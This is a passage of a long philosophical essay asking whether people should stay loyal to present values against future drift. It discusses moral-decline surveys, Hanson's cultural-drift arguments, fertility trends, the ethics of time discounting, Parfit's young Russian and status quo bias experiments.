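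They then asked Americans to rate how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were in various years, on a scale from 1 to 7. In one of these studies, the average was 5.20 for the year the participant was born, 4.89 for the year the participant turned 20, and 4.28 for 2020. Younger and older participants saw the same decline per year. In another study, participants also rated people 20 and 40 years before their own birth and saw no decline over that period, so they thought the decline had begun around the time they were born.

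To find out whether people had become worse, Mastroianni and Gilbert gathered 107 survey questions about the present, such as whether someone had recently let a stranger go ahead in a queue. More than four million Americans had answered these questions between 1965 and 2020. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 percent of the variation in the answers. Mastroianni and Gilbert also cite research showing that people cooperated more in laboratory games in 2017 than in 1956. When they offered participants money to guess this trend correctly, the participants guessed that cooperation had fallen.

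Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that two familiar effects together explain the belief in moral decline. People notice bad news about strangers more than good news, so the present looks bad, and bad memories fade faster than good ones, so the past looks better than it was. Clearer Thinking's *Replication of a study from “The illusion of moral decline”* (2024) repeated the study that asked about the years before participants were born, with 533 Americans, and found the same pattern. This supports the finding that people think the decline began around the time they were born. It doesn't show that memory and bad news cause the belief, as Mastroianni and Gilbert acknowledge.

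Alexander doubts that the surveys show morality to be stable. Most of the repeated questions cover only about 2000 to 2015. In one of the few older series, the share of respondents who say most people can be trusted fell from about 45 to 30 percent in some fifty years, yet the method counts this as a negligible change. He suspects, but is not sure, that the statistic makes large changes look small.

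The arithmetic supports his point. If trust falls steadily from 45 to 30 percent, the average is 37.5 percent, and the variance of individual yes-or-no answers is 0.375 × 0.625, or about 0.234. The variance due to the year is 0.15² ÷ 12, or about 0.0019. So the year explains only 0.8 percent of the variation, even though the share of people who trust others has fallen by a third. On a question where the year explains 0.3 percent, opinion could still have moved by about nine points. Changes of that size in opposite directions might cancel out, and the average wouldn't reveal them.

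Some other research points to a decline. *Empathy Changes Among Chinese College Students in the Context of Marketization* combines many earlier studies and finds that these students' measured empathy fell between 2009 and 2019. It also cites a decline among American students between 1979 and 2009. But students are a narrow group, and people who score lower on empathy tests don't necessarily treat others worse.

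More importantly for the ancestor argument, Mastroianni and Gilbert studied whether people live up to standards that nearly everyone shares, while our question is what happens when the standards themselves change. They left out topics whose moral importance had changed, such as men holding doors for women, and topics that divide people, such as going to church. Mastroianni grants that someone who thinks same-sex marriage is wrong will certainly think that America has become less moral.

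Alexander thinks many complaints about moral decline come from judging the present by older values. Someone born in 1940 learned that morality meant chastity, churchgoing and hard work, and by that standard 2020 is worse, partly because people in 2020 aren't trying to meet it. This would also explain why the decline seems to people to begin when they were born. As further support, he cites the slightly lower ratings participants gave to people living 40 years before their own birth than to those living 20 years before it, but the difference was not statistically significant in either the original study or the replication. His explanation also fits awkwardly with the ratings because participants were judging kindness and honesty, not chastity.

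It does fit the Roman historian Livy, whose lament about moral decay Mastroianni and Gilbert quote. Livy admired the early republic, when by tradition a husband could kill his wife for drinking. According to a history that Hanson quotes, fathers had absolute authority over their families in the fifth century BC, but women had gained much more freedom by the first century BC, when Livy was born. So Livy may have been right that Romans had abandoned the old standards, and we can be glad they did.

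The illusion, if it is one, gives us little reason to discount our dismay at the Descendants, because we haven't been reading bad news about them and have no fading memories of a time before them. At most, it should make us suspicious when someone cites the feeling that things are getting worse as evidence that they are.

### Evidence that could settle it

A direct test would expose people to another society's values and see whether they came to endorse them for reasons rather than from habit. Migrants could be studied this way, but those who come to share their new neighbours' views may only have got used to them. Comparing migration in both directions would help. If people who move from strict societies to permissive ones change as much as people who move the other way, habit alone could explain the change. If one group changes much more than the other, people may be drawn to the values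 themselves, although wealth and safety could also explain the difference.

In a 1753 letter, Benjamin Franklin wrote that Native American children brought up among the colonists would return to their own people for good after a single visit. He also wrote that colonists captured young by Native Americans and ransomed by their friends soon slipped away to the woods again. If he was right, people who had tried both ways of life tended to choose the Native American one. But his report is an anecdote, and he was using it to argue that people dislike work.

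Converts would be useful evidence for similar reasons, especially when leaving and joining are equally easy. Most young Amish people in the United States see something of the outside world and then choose baptism into the church. This suggests people can still value obedience and piety after seeing the alternative. But those who leave risk losing their families, so the choice isn't a fair comparison of the two ways of life.

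Researchers could also bring together people from traditional and liberal communities, let each side argue its case over several months, and record who changed their minds and why. They would need to check later whether the changes lasted. *Reading a book can change your mind* followed readers of *The Omnivore's Dilemma*, a long, well-argued book about food, and found that only some of the changes in their attitudes lasted a year. If the two communities kept converging long after the meetings ended, Mowshowitz's optimism about the ancients would look more plausible. If each side could state the other's case fairly and still preferred its own, that would support Hanson, at least for the values they had discussed.

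## Are present values a product of rare wealth that competition will end?

Robin Hanson thinks that many of our values won't last, because only unusually rich people can afford them. For most of history people lived near subsistence, with just enough income to survive and raise the children who would replace them. Families that spent much of their income on other things left fewer descendants. We can spend our money and time on nearly anything and still live to old age, but Hanson expects this freedom to end when our wealth does.

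Hanson made the argument in 2009 in *This is the Dream Time*, on Overcoming Bias. The title refers to the "dreamtime" of Aboriginal Australians, a time whose events, according to the account he quotes, established their society's values and laws. Hanson applies the term to the present era, in which wealth lets people hold beliefs and values that don't help them survive or reproduce.

### Outgrowing the galaxy

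The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Income per person rises only while total income grows faster than the population.
2. Total income can't keep growing fast forever, because there is only so much matter to make things from.
3. If people are free to have as many children as they like, some groups will grow faster than the economy.
4. So income per person will eventually fall to near subsistence.
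5. Near subsistence mistakes are costly, so behaviour will become adaptive again.

Hanson supports the second step with a calculation. If income doubled only once a century, far more slowly than it does now, it would multiply by 2^10,000, or about 10^3000, in a million years. Our galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. After 233 doublings, or about 23,000 years, income would have grown more than 10^70-fold, so every atom in the galaxy would have to yield as much as the whole world economy does today.

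The calculation shows only that income can't outpace a growing population forever. It doesn't show that anyone will be poor, because if the population stopped at ten billion, those people could stay rich for a very long time without any economic growth. The argument therefore depends on the third step.

Hanson knows that people in richer countries have fewer children, but he pointed to groups such as the Hutterites, the Hmong and the Mormons, which were growing much faster than their neighbours. If one group keeps growing and its children keep its ways, the habits of the majority hardly matter in the long run. A group of one million that doubles every twenty years passes eight billion after thirteen doublings, or 260 years.

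He expects our distant descendants to have spread through space and split into many local cultures, with few important discoveries left to make. He thinks most will be poor but "basically happy". He also thinks our descendants will have more in common with our foraging ancestors than with us.

### Why Hanson calls our values delusions

Hanson uses "delusions" to mean "wildly false beliefs and non-adaptive values that matter". Our ancestors also believed many false things, but he thinks their errors suited their world and rarely hurt them much. He thinks ours do more damage, partly because wealth lets people act on a crazy belief for decades without starving. Knowledge has also grown so fast that anything seems possible, and people hesitate to call any idea absurd.

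Other causes come from having minds that evolved in poorer conditions than ours. Hanson thinks we evolved to show off our good qualities without noticing. For example, we pay doctors partly to show that we care about our relatives, though we believe we do it to make them well. He thinks people show off more in good times, because allies and a reputation last into bad times and few goods do. By our ancestors' standards we live in a very long good time, so we spend heavily on leisure, medicine, charity and morals.

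We also think about distant matters abstractly, a habit that on his account evolved mainly to make a good impression, and we now have many more such matters to think about. Our ancestors occasionally heard stories and music around a campfire, while we hear them all day from professionals who move and persuade us far better than anyone in a tribe could.

Hanson's label covers both mistakes and differences in what people want. If he is right that much medical spending doesn't make people healthier, people who buy it to be healthy are making a mistake by their own standards. A woman who spends her evenings on music because she loves it need not believe anything false. Hanson told The Generalist's *Modern Meditations* (2025) that certain pieces of music stop him in his tracks, and named Enya and Vangelis among the artists who move him. The poor descendants he predicts may think evenings spent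 on music are wasted, but that would be because they want something else.

### Minds that want copies, and minds that want nothing

The 2009 essay barely covers what adaptive descendants would want. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), Hanson predicts that they will knowingly value descendants for their own sake. His reason is that our desires for sex, status and much else used to result in children, but such desires can misfire in new surroundings, as when contraception separates sex from children. A creature that wanted descendants directly could work out how to get them in any surroundings.

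Hanson thinks this holds for biological and artificial descendants alike, and under any government. If a democracy or an autocrat decided who could reproduce, selection would favour those who were good at influencing the democracy or pleasing the autocrat, and they would seek influence as a means to having descendants. The Descendants in the running example, who prize output as well as copies, might then later come to value output only as a means to more copies.

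He also warns people not to confuse spreading something with winning. Suppose you make the colour purple popular. If the habits that led you to promote it leave fewer descendants than rival habits do, there will eventually be too few people like you to keep it popular.

On the day he published the post, Hanson added a qualification that weakens the prediction. There may be many stable arrangements, and in some, maximizing descendants might also serve other values. For example, if people trusted only those with real friends, having friends could help a person leave more descendants. Hanson doubts that such an arrangement would last.

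The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes two worse outcomes, both involving minds that run on computers and can be copied and altered. In one, minds find it cheaper to buy mental functions from specialists than to keep their own, as a company might hire an outside accountant. They hand over one function after another, until the economy is still busy but perhaps nobody in it is conscious. In the other, minds stay conscious but give up humour, love, art, dancing and anything else that isn't profitable. Such activities may have evolved partly as signals that are hard to fake, since a weak or sick person can't dance all night. Minds that could inspect each other's abilities directly wouldn't need these signals.

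A small handicap would be enough to shrink a group's share of wealth to almost nothing. Imagined as a simple case, two groups start with equal wealth, and one grows a tenth of a percentage point a year more slowly because its members spend time playing, which the other group never does. After 1,000 years the playful group has about 27 percent of the total, and after 4,600 years it has 1 percent. It may still be larger and richer than when it started, so its falling share becomes a loss only when growth stops and the groups compete for the same matter.

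Bostrom argues that we can't count on evolution to keep producing what we value just because it has so far, and that under some conditions only worldwide coordination could prevent the loss of what we value.

Poverty alone would not produce his scenarios. Foragers and peasants lived near subsistence, yet they sang, danced and had friends. Poverty would probably take away long schooling, retirement and some of our freedom to live as we choose, but friendship has survived it before. Competition threatens friendship only if competitors can also redesign minds cheaply.

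### Hanson's second thoughts

In 2024, almost fifteen years after the essay, Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that he had come close to his current view but missed it. He had seen that modern cultures vary less and face weaker selection, but not that they also change faster from within. He had also compared our era with those before and after it without asking how things might change during it. He now thinks our culture is decaying. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* summarizes a 2024 talk in which he said he was scared.

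Hanson's *Our Big Oops* (2025) gives the clearest version, comparing cultural evolution to driving. A driver stays on the road only if the car isn't too fast, the bends aren't too sharp and the steering responds quickly enough. Cultural evolution similarly needs many different cultures, strong selection among them and slow change. Three hundred years ago, there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease soon removed any that went badly wrong. Since then, most of them have merged into a single culture of world elites, which is too rich and peaceful to die out. Its heroes are activists who change its norms for reasons that have little to do with survival.

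As in *Fear Change*, he worries about shared norms, not tools. He thinks norms partly change at random and partly drift back toward the habits of foragers. The symptoms he lists include low fertility, mental illness, drug addiction, overregulation, and overspending on schools and medicine.

Some of his evidence comes from companies. On The Jim Rutt Show, he argued that managers usually fail to repair a company's culture, even though they have strong reasons to and can fire almost anyone. Industries improve mainly because good companies replace bad ones. He infers that large cultures, whose leaders have less power and weaker incentives, will rarely repair themselves. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because people don't agree on the purpose of a culture the way investors agree on the purpose of a company.

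He has also tried to estimate how weak selection has become. In *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?*, he asked five AI language models how much faster a healthy process would correct harmful habits than today's does. The middle answer was about 5.5 times, so a correction that once took 50 years would now take 275. This is little more than a guess, since it rests only on the models' answers.

Hanson now criticizes value change as well as defending strange descendants. One of the slogans he proposed in October 2026, in *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift*, is "Change Hows, Not Whys", meaning that people should experiment with means and be conservative about ends. He remains tolerant of artificial minds, as his post *Don't Other AIs* from nine days earlier shows.

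The slogan doesn't specify which ends to keep. On Hanson's account, our values have been drifting for centuries, so keeping today's would preserve the drift. The values that selection last tested were closer to those of the Ancestors, and Hanson expects them to return in some form. In a 2013 passage quoted by Econlib, he predicted that the morality of our poorer descendants would look more like that of traditional farmers. More recently he has said that insular, fertile groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) are on course to replace our civilization, as Christians took over the Roman Empire by doubling every twenty years for three centuries. Our successors might therefore resemble the Ancestors more than the Descendants.

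A reader of Overcoming Bias asked why this bothers Hanson, if fertile groups outcompeting the rest is exactly the cultural evolution he wants. Part of Hanson's answer would be that the transition involves decline, and that the winners will grow rich and start drifting too, so that civilizations keep rising and falling. But he also regrets what would disappear, including democracy, gender equality, open inquiry and the norm against beating children. Adaptiveness can't explain that regret, since the groups he expects to win do without some of these things. He wants them to last because he values them, which is also why Katja Grace wants friendship to last.

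Hanson's account of his own feelings fits this. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes an essay in which he says that his culture's songs and stories bring tears to his eyes, and that he feels betrayed because he can no longer be loyal to its key norms.

### What the birth figures show

Both versions of Hanson's argument depend on births. A population holds steady in the long run if women have about 2.1 children each, or somewhat more where many children die. According to IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026), humanity has probably fallen below that level for the first time, which no war or pandemic had ever caused. *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It* (Fernández-Villaverde, 2026) points out that the decline is concentrated in low- and middle-income countries. The Freedom Frequency names Colombia, Thailand and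 Guatemala as places where births are falling fastest.

For the next few generations, the world is moving away from the crowded future Hanson described in 2009. He accepts this, saying that births peaked in 2016 and that the population will start to shrink in about thirty years, after which innovation will "grind to a halt". His forecast about innovation assumes machines won't take over much of the research.

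He also calls falling fertility the clearest evidence that our values have drifted, but the figures don't show that. *Terra Incognita* (Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026) attributes the fall to modern life, which makes it easy to have no children and expensive to have a third. If this is right, people could care about children as much as their grandparents did and have fewer because raising them costs more. Fernández-Villaverde calls this explanation speculative and says the puzzle is unsolved.

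The growth of subgroups is harder to dismiss, but less dependable than Hanson's arithmetic requires. Hutterite women had around ten children each in the mid-twentieth century and about half as many by the century's end. In Utah, where Mormons are the largest religious group, fertility is now below replacement. In his recent posts Hanson cites the Amish and the Haredim instead. He gives no source for their doubling time, though the Amish figure looks right. Common estimates put the Amish at roughly 5,000 in 1900 and 400,000 today, a little over six doublings in about 125 years.

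He would reply that one lasting exception is enough. But that group would also have to keep its birth rate high as it grew. The Amish rely on hospitals, roads and courts that other people run, and they mostly leave school at about fourteen. If everyone were Amish, some would have to train as surgeons, and long schooling tends to go with small families. The early Christians aren't a close parallel either, because they grew largely by converting their neighbours and so didn't depend on keeping birth rates high.

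People also may not stay free to have as many children as they like. A reader of Overcoming Bias thought that governments would restrict reproduction wherever it caused trouble for those in charge, and leave it free where few people wanted many children. China limited most urban couples to one child from around 1980 to 2015, so a state can do it, though China's policy involved terrible coercion. Hanson's answer is again that selection would favor people with influence over the government. That would change which people multiply, but it wouldn't make everyone poor if the government kept total numbers down.

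Artificial minds fit Hanson's premise much better than humans do. A human generation takes decades, while a program can be copied as soon as someone supplies a machine to run it. Hanson expects human-level AI to earn "Malthusian wages", just enough to cover the cost of running it. If copying is unrestricted, which depends on who controls the machines, the return to subsistence might take years rather than generations, even without high-fertility groups like the Amish.

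### If he is right about the future

Even if competition eventually ends the conditions our values need, that won't show the values were bad unless evolution tracks moral truth. Hanson comes close to treating survival as the test of values in *Prefer Evolved To Folk Morality* (2026), where he says that the universe "only speaks on morals via evolution". But he also says there that morals go on varying without converging on any truth, and if so, a rule's survival isn't evidence that it is right. A reader of *Overcoming Sincere Prestige Bias* mentions the Shakers, a celibate Christian sect that has almost died out. Their decline shows that a celibate sect has trouble replacing its members, not that they were wrong to let women lead their church alongside men in the eighteenth century.

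Hanson mostly avoids this confusion when he states his view carefully. He told The Generalist that a moral code can help a culture win, but that he knows of no objective way to agree on the right one. His usual argument is that maladaptive groups disappear, so anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants needs descendants who last. That is correct, and it gives someone who values friendship a reason to care about survival, but no reason to value friendship less.

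She might instead conclude that her values are rare and therefore worth protecting. Rarity alone doesn't make anything valuable. But if friendship or open inquiry is good, and most eras have little room for it, then an era that has room for it has an unusual opportunity. Hanson's 2009 essay supports this more than its mocking tone suggests. He says that a few choices made in the dreamtime could permanently change what our descendants can do, for good or ill. He later compares us to people who have an hour to pack one suitcase before invaders reach their city. What they pack matters, but getting out matters more, because a value lasts only as part of a way of life that lasts. On this advice, someone who cares about open inquiry should try to establish it in a group that will still have descendants in 200 years.

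One could also conclude that resistance is pointless. The 2009 essay ends with the image of tragedies about dreamtime people who saw the "slow stable adaptive eons" coming and failed to prevent them. If nothing can be done, it makes sense to stop trying, but certainty doesn't make the loss any smaller. A doctor who can't cure a patient doesn't decide that the illness is harmless. And if the end can be postponed, the delay is worthwhile, since another thousand years of friendship would be worth having even if friendship then disappeared.

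In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson describes a way out, which is to stop evolution or slow it to a crawl. This would take a strong government over the whole civilization, and it would work only until we met expanding aliens who had never stopped evolving. He fears that such a civilization would slowly rot while it clung to its old values, and says that this "doesn't at all seem worth the cost to me". But someone who minds the loss of friendship more than Hanson does could reasonably accept greater drawbacks to prevent it.

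## Is favouring present values like discounting the future?

How much we should give up so that people in 2526 can still have friends depends partly on how much weight we should give that year. Many economists give distant years very little weight, and most philosophers think this is unfair to the people who will live then. A critic of loyalty to present values can argue similarly that if we shouldn't favour people for living now, perhaps we shouldn't favour values for being held now.

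### The case against pure time preference

Economists use a discount rate to compare costs today with benefits later. A well-known formula, which goes back to the mathematician Frank Ramsey's 1928 work, is *r* = δ + η*g*. Here *r* is the lowest return that makes a public project worth its cost, *g* is the rate at which consumption grows, and η reflects how much less an extra pound is worth to richer people. The term δ is the rate of pure time preference. Ord's *Robust Longterm Comparisons* describes it as the amount by which we should discount later benefits after allowing for everything else, including greater wealth and the chance that society will no longer exist.

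At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, a benefit 500 years away counts for 1 ÷ 1.01^500, or about 0.7 percent, of the same benefit now, so saving one life today would matter as much as saving about 145 lives in 2526. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen writes in *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿?* that the economist William Nordhaus set this rate, δ, at 1.5 percent in his work on climate change. Nicholas Stern set it at 0.1 percent, and only to allow for the risk of human extinction. This difference largely explains why the two disagreed about how fast to cut emissions.

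The usual objection to pure time preference is that when something happens does not matter in itself. *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases* traces this argument back at least to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. Ramsey called pure time preference "ethically indefensible" and thought that it "arises merely from the weakness of the imagination" (quoted in Lloyd 2021, *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*).

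Parfit (1981), in *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate*, explains that discounting tempts people because remoteness in time roughly correlates with things that do matter. Predictions about the distant future are often less reliable, later people may be richer, and money we receive early can earn interest. Parfit says we should count these things directly, because the correlation is only rough. For example, if an airport would destroy beautiful countryside, people would lose the enjoyment of it every year. Nobody can invest this year's enjoyment of a view, so interest gives us no reason to give less weight to the losses in later years.

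Lloyd is one of the few philosophers who defend pure time preference. He imagines someone who can stop only one of two missiles, the first of which will kill 5,000 people in five days and the second 6,000 in seventy years. Many people he asked would stop the first. He also cites a survey in which the median respondent thought that saving 324 lives in a hundred years was as good as saving 100 this year, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2 percent a year. The psychologist who ran the survey doubted how robust some of these answers were, since asking the question may suggest that future lives count for less. But if Lloyd is right, favouring present values is not objectionable simply because it resembles discounting the future.

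### Why the two look alike

Suppose a woman in 2026 hopes that people in 2526 will put friendship above output. In 2006 she put ambition first and hoped that future people would be ambitious. By 2046 she may put solitude first. At each point she wants the future to follow the values she holds at the time, and she expects to prefer her new values once she has them. The critic says she is really favouring the present, whatever she values at the time.

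Someone who discounts the future behaves similarly. In 2026 he gives most weight to 2026, and a year later he gives most weight to 2027. The philosopher John Broome, whom Mogensen discusses, objects that such a planner can foresee that his later valuations will conflict with his earlier ones. The woman can also foresee such a conflict in her own valuations.

In Minds Almost Meeting's *Future Generations*, Hanson offers another reason to be suspicious of our preference for present values. In a standard puzzle, a transporter scans your body, throws away the old atoms and builds a copy of you on a planet below. He says people about to step in are evenly split on whether they will be the person who steps out, but anyone who has just stepped out is sure they were the person who stepped in. We accept changes that led to us more readily than changes that lead away from us. Callard replies that we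 know more when we look back. That explains some of the difference, but Hanson could answer that the Descendants will also know more about their past, and will look back on our objections just as calmly.

### Moving only the date

A description can identify something without giving our reason for caring about it. You can call a song "the one the radio played at noon", but if you love it, you would love it just as much if it had been played at midnight. Similarly, "our present values" may just be a convenient way to refer to friendship, autonomy and the other things we value.

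We can check by keeping what someone values fixed and moving only its date. Compare two histories with equally many people, and assume that we are equally certain of both and that neither costs us anything:

| | In 2026 | In 2526 |
|---|---|---|
| History A | People have friends | People live only for output |
| History B | People live only for output | People have friends |

A woman who is loyal to friendship has no reason to prefer one history to the other. If she discounted at 1 percent a year, friendship would count for 1 in History A and about 0.007 in History B, so she would strongly prefer A. The test also applies to the past. If she thinks a friendless village in 1526 was missing something, she is judging it by her own values rather than those of 1526, and she doesn't care less because the villagers are long dead.

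This answers the critic's point about her changing values. When she put friendship first in 2026, she concluded that she had been wrong in 2006 and that friendship had mattered all along, not that ambition had been best until then. Her opinion changed, but at each stage she applied it equally to every date.

Some people do fail the test. One man would be horrified if friendship vanished in 2046 but wouldn't mind if it vanished in 2526, although he grants that the loss would be the same and equally certain. Another is loyal to whatever is current, so he defends friendship today but would call it out of date and no longer worth having if everyone stopped wanting it. An Ancestor might defend the rites only by saying "this is how we live now", in which case she would have no complaint about us, because we no longer live that way.

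Parfit calls a desire like the second man's conditional on its own persistence, meaning that we want it satisfied only as long as we still have it. Grace's liking for broccoli is conditional in this way, but a parent's wish that her children be safe is not, and neither is many people's attachment to friendship.

The pious Ancestor who wants the rites kept in every century passes the test. So do the Descendants, if they think our century also needed more output. All three generations in the earlier table, where each rated its own world highest, could pass. Passing therefore shows that someone isn't favouring a particular date, but not that her values are good or that she isn't attached to what she values merely because it already exists.

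Greene (2024), in *Social bias, not time bias*, argues for a similar change of focus in the debate over future generations. We seem to prefer our own pleasures sooner and our own pains later, but our attitude to future people may depend more on how we are related to them than on when they live.

### Changing values within one life

A change in values is harder to ignore within one life, because the person has to live with what she chose when she cared about other things.

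*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse, even if he later begs her to agree. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist. Years later, the middle-aged husband asks her to let him revoke the document. She may feel that she owes something to two different men, and that only the young one could release her from the promise.

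The young man is not discounting his future, because he wants the peasants to have the land whether he is twenty-five or fifty. He need not care any less about his later self's health or comfort than about his present health or comfort. He only refuses to let his later self's opinions decide what happens to the land. A critic of discounting can blame him if he leaves his older self to starve, but distrusting his older self's politics is a different fault.

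He fears that his ideals will fade, but he might instead change his mind because he learns something, for example that the peasants would soon lose the land to moneylenders. A weakness of his plan is that the document treats both changes alike. A wise wife might ask which had happened, and consent only if her husband gave a reason that the young man would have accepted, though consenting would break the letter of her promise. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) argues that the case is more complicated than Parfit supposes, and that living as he describes might be far harder than he allows.

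Thomas Nagel approaches the same problem from the opposite direction in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He thinks reasons hold across time. If you will be in Italy in six weeks and will need to speak Italian, you have a reason to start learning it now. He then considers a man who prizes risk, spontaneity and strong emotions, but expects to prize security, status and wealth in twenty years. Nagel sees two possible answers to whether this man should start saving. The man may be so sure his later values are worthless that he gives them no weight. But if he treats both sets of values as tastes, he has some reason to keep a respectable life open to himself.

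Parfit adds a problem about past desires. When he was young, he wanted to be a poet, even if he later stopped wanting to. Few people think this desire gives him a reason to write poems after he has lost it. But if future desires count now because time makes no difference, past desires should count too. This is harder to accept for ideals, because someone who has rejected the ideals of their youth would have to act partly on principles they believe are false.

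In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person should choose by a weighted average of the values of her past, present and future selves. We can illustrate this with the Russian, using invented scores out of 10. At fifteen he thought that a son should keep the family's land together, at twenty-five he is a socialist, and at fifty he will like being rich.

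| | At fifteen | At twenty-five | At fifty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the land away | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Keep it | 9 | 2 | 8 |

If the three selves get weights of 10, 50 and 40 percent, giving the land away scores 0.1 + 4.5 + 1.2 = 5.8, and keeping it scores 0.9 + 1.0 + 3.2 = 5.1. With weights of 20, 40 and 40 percent, giving it away scores 5.0 and keeping it scores 5.8. So the result depends on weights that someone has to choose, and Pettigrew doesn't think reason requires everyone to use the same ones. The young Russian could give his later self a small weight, and the option he already wanted would then score higher.

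### From selves to generations

One might put the Ancestors, us and the Descendants in the Russian's three columns and average their values too. Parfit (1973) makes this seem a small step. He holds that the unity of a life comes in degrees, so a later self may count as a different person from the one who made a promise, and that the boundary between lives matters less than we assume.

But the main reason for averaging within a life is that one person must make a single plan and live with it. Mogensen points out that attitudes can be inconsistent only if they belong to one unified outlook. If you believe something and I deny it, neither of us is inconsistent. Generations consist of different people with different loyalties, so one generation doesn't contradict itself when the next disagrees with it. Even if Parfit is right that a later self can be like another person, that would only make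 our duties to our later selves more like our duties to others. We owe other people concern for their welfare, but we don't ordinarily owe them a say in what we value.

Averaging would also favour the values of whoever multiplies most. One life contains a limited number of years, but there could be a trillion Descendants to our eight billion. If everybody got equal weight, they would outweigh us 125 to 1 because they value making copies. If every generation got equal weight instead, we would have to decide how to divide minds that copy themselves daily into generations.

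We also partly decide who the later voters will be. People tend to approve of whatever shaped them, so we can't use the average to choose which generation to bring about.

Nagel's second answer applies here better than Pettigrew's sum does. A young man who isn't certain of his values can keep some savings without adopting his later self's love of status. Likewise, we can leave the Descendants room to live in ways we wouldn't choose without giving output a fixed share of our concern. We can also treat their disagreement as a possible sign that we have missed something.

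### Caring more about nearer generations

Stern described the argument from partiality as the only ethical argument for pure time preference "that has some traction". Partiality means giving something more weight because it is one's own. Mogensen develops the argument. He cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but he doesn't think that other people have a lower moral status. So even if a person's date of birth doesn't affect her moral status, it doesn't follow that we must care about everyone equally. The next generation are our children, or our nephews and nieces, and the one after that are our grandchildren. If we may be partial to our relatives, and the tie weakens with each generation, we may give each generation somewhat less weight than the one before.

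In 1981, Parfit had already allowed that effects on our children might concern us more than effects on our grandchildren, but he doubted that effects on the fifth generation should concern us more than effects on the sixth, so he thought the discount should level off. He also thought kinship makes no difference when our acts would inflict severe harm. Mogensen rejects the claim about harm, since most people think it is worse to divert a runaway trolley onto your own child than onto a stranger. He accepts that the discount must level off, because partiality adds to the concern we owe everybody, so a distant descendant can't count for less than a stranger alive today.

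That limits the discount a good deal. At 1.5 percent a year, one of us would count for as much as 1,710 people living 500 years from now, and we could accept this only if we would also put one of us ahead of 1,710 living strangers. Mogensen calls this an excessive degree of clan loyalty and suggests that a future person's weight should never fall below 1/500 of ours. At a constant rate of 1 percent, it would fall below that after about 625 years.

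Another problem is that most people in the future won't be descended from any particular one of us. Mogensen responds with a case in which two mothers, Hiroko and Nadezhda, can work together to save two of three drowning people, who are Hiroko's child, Nadezhda's child and a stranger. Hiroko alone has no reason to prefer Nadezhda's child to the stranger, but the two women together have most reason to save both children. Perhaps humanity acting together can similarly be partial to the next generation as a whole. Mogensen leaves open what sort of group could have such reasons.

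The argument from partiality is about whose lives count for more, and it gives present values little support. In the podcast with Callard, Hanson imagines a grocer whose family has run the same shop for ten generations, and whose children want to write software instead. The grocer's partiality to his children gives him a reason to help them, even though his loyalty to the shop gives him a reason to object. Similarly, a grandmother who is partial to her grandchildren might want them to have plenty of output if output is what they love. Kinship can explain why she cares more about her grandchildren's loneliness than about loneliness in 2526, but it can't explain why friendship is better than output.

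Mogensen also considers a tie closer to what the critic suspects. People who live through the same events may owe each other some solidarity, as soldiers who fought in the same war do. He thinks sharing a moment in history is far too weak a bond to justify much discounting. If so, it would also be a poor basis for imposing our era's values on later ones.

The Descendants don't fit neatly into this debate. Mogensen uses "kinship" broadly, for whatever relationships make family members matter specially to one another, so minds that we had raised might qualify. If they didn't, they would still be strangers, and by his reasoning their suffering would count at least as much as a living stranger's. Lloyd mentions other writers who explain discounting by "moral similarity", meaning that we feel less for people whose culture and values we expect to differ from ours. That view would allow us to care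 less about a Descendant's pain because she loves output, which is much worse than wishing that she had friends.

### Discounting by change

Discussing people who worry that AI will speed up value drift, Hanson once suggested in passing that altruistic discount rates should scale with how fast things change rather than with calendar time. He also said that faster drift matters most to people with middling discount rates. This makes sense, because someone who cares only about the next few years will see little of the drift, and someone who doesn't discount at all will care about the long future after the drift whenever it begins.

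Discounting by calendar time and discounting by cultural change could give very different results. Hanson imagines a decade with a thousand years' worth of cultural change. At a discount rate of 1 percent per calendar year, people at the end of that decade count for about 90 percent as much as people now. If the 1 percent applies to each year's worth of cultural change instead, they count for about 1/21,000 as much.

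With this suggestion he concedes that time itself isn't what matters, but he still has to explain why change would matter. If change is a sign of lost friendship and music, someone who cares about these things has already counted their loss, and discounting for change would count it twice. She would also undervalue a future in which technology had changed completely but people still had friends. If change is a sign of weakening kinship, his suggestion is more plausible, because minds that copy themselves daily could pass through hundreds of generations in a year. But then Mogensen's limit applies, and one part in 21,000 is far below it.

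Change can also make our efforts less reliable, which is a good reason to discount the future even if future people matter as much as we do. *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* says that donors probably shouldn't assign less moral value to future beings, but should allow for extinction, expropriation and value drift when they decide whether to spend now or later. A donor who invests money for a cause may stop caring about the cause, as may whoever inherits the fund. Similarly, if the young Russian were free to give the land away at once, he would have a reason to do it before his ideals faded, even if he thought the next century's peasants mattered as much as those of his own.

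## Is favouring present values status quo bias?

A woman can care equally about friendship in every century and still care about it mainly because it already existed when she was born. Her attachment could be status quo bias, an unjustified preference for something because it is the existing state of affairs. Imagining friendship moved from one century to another, as in the two histories, won't reveal this bias.

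### Mugs, portfolios and power cuts

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) reviews some of the evidence that people have status quo bias. In one experiment, students filled in a questionnaire and received either a decorated mug or a large Swiss chocolate bar, which they could then swap for the other. The experimenters handed out the gifts at random, so about half of the students should have got the one they liked less, but roughly 90 percent kept what they had.

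In another experiment, people said how they would invest money inherited from a great-uncle. The options were a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. Some people saw only this list. Others read that much of the money was already in one of the four and that moving it would cost almost nothing. An option was much more popular when described as the existing investment.

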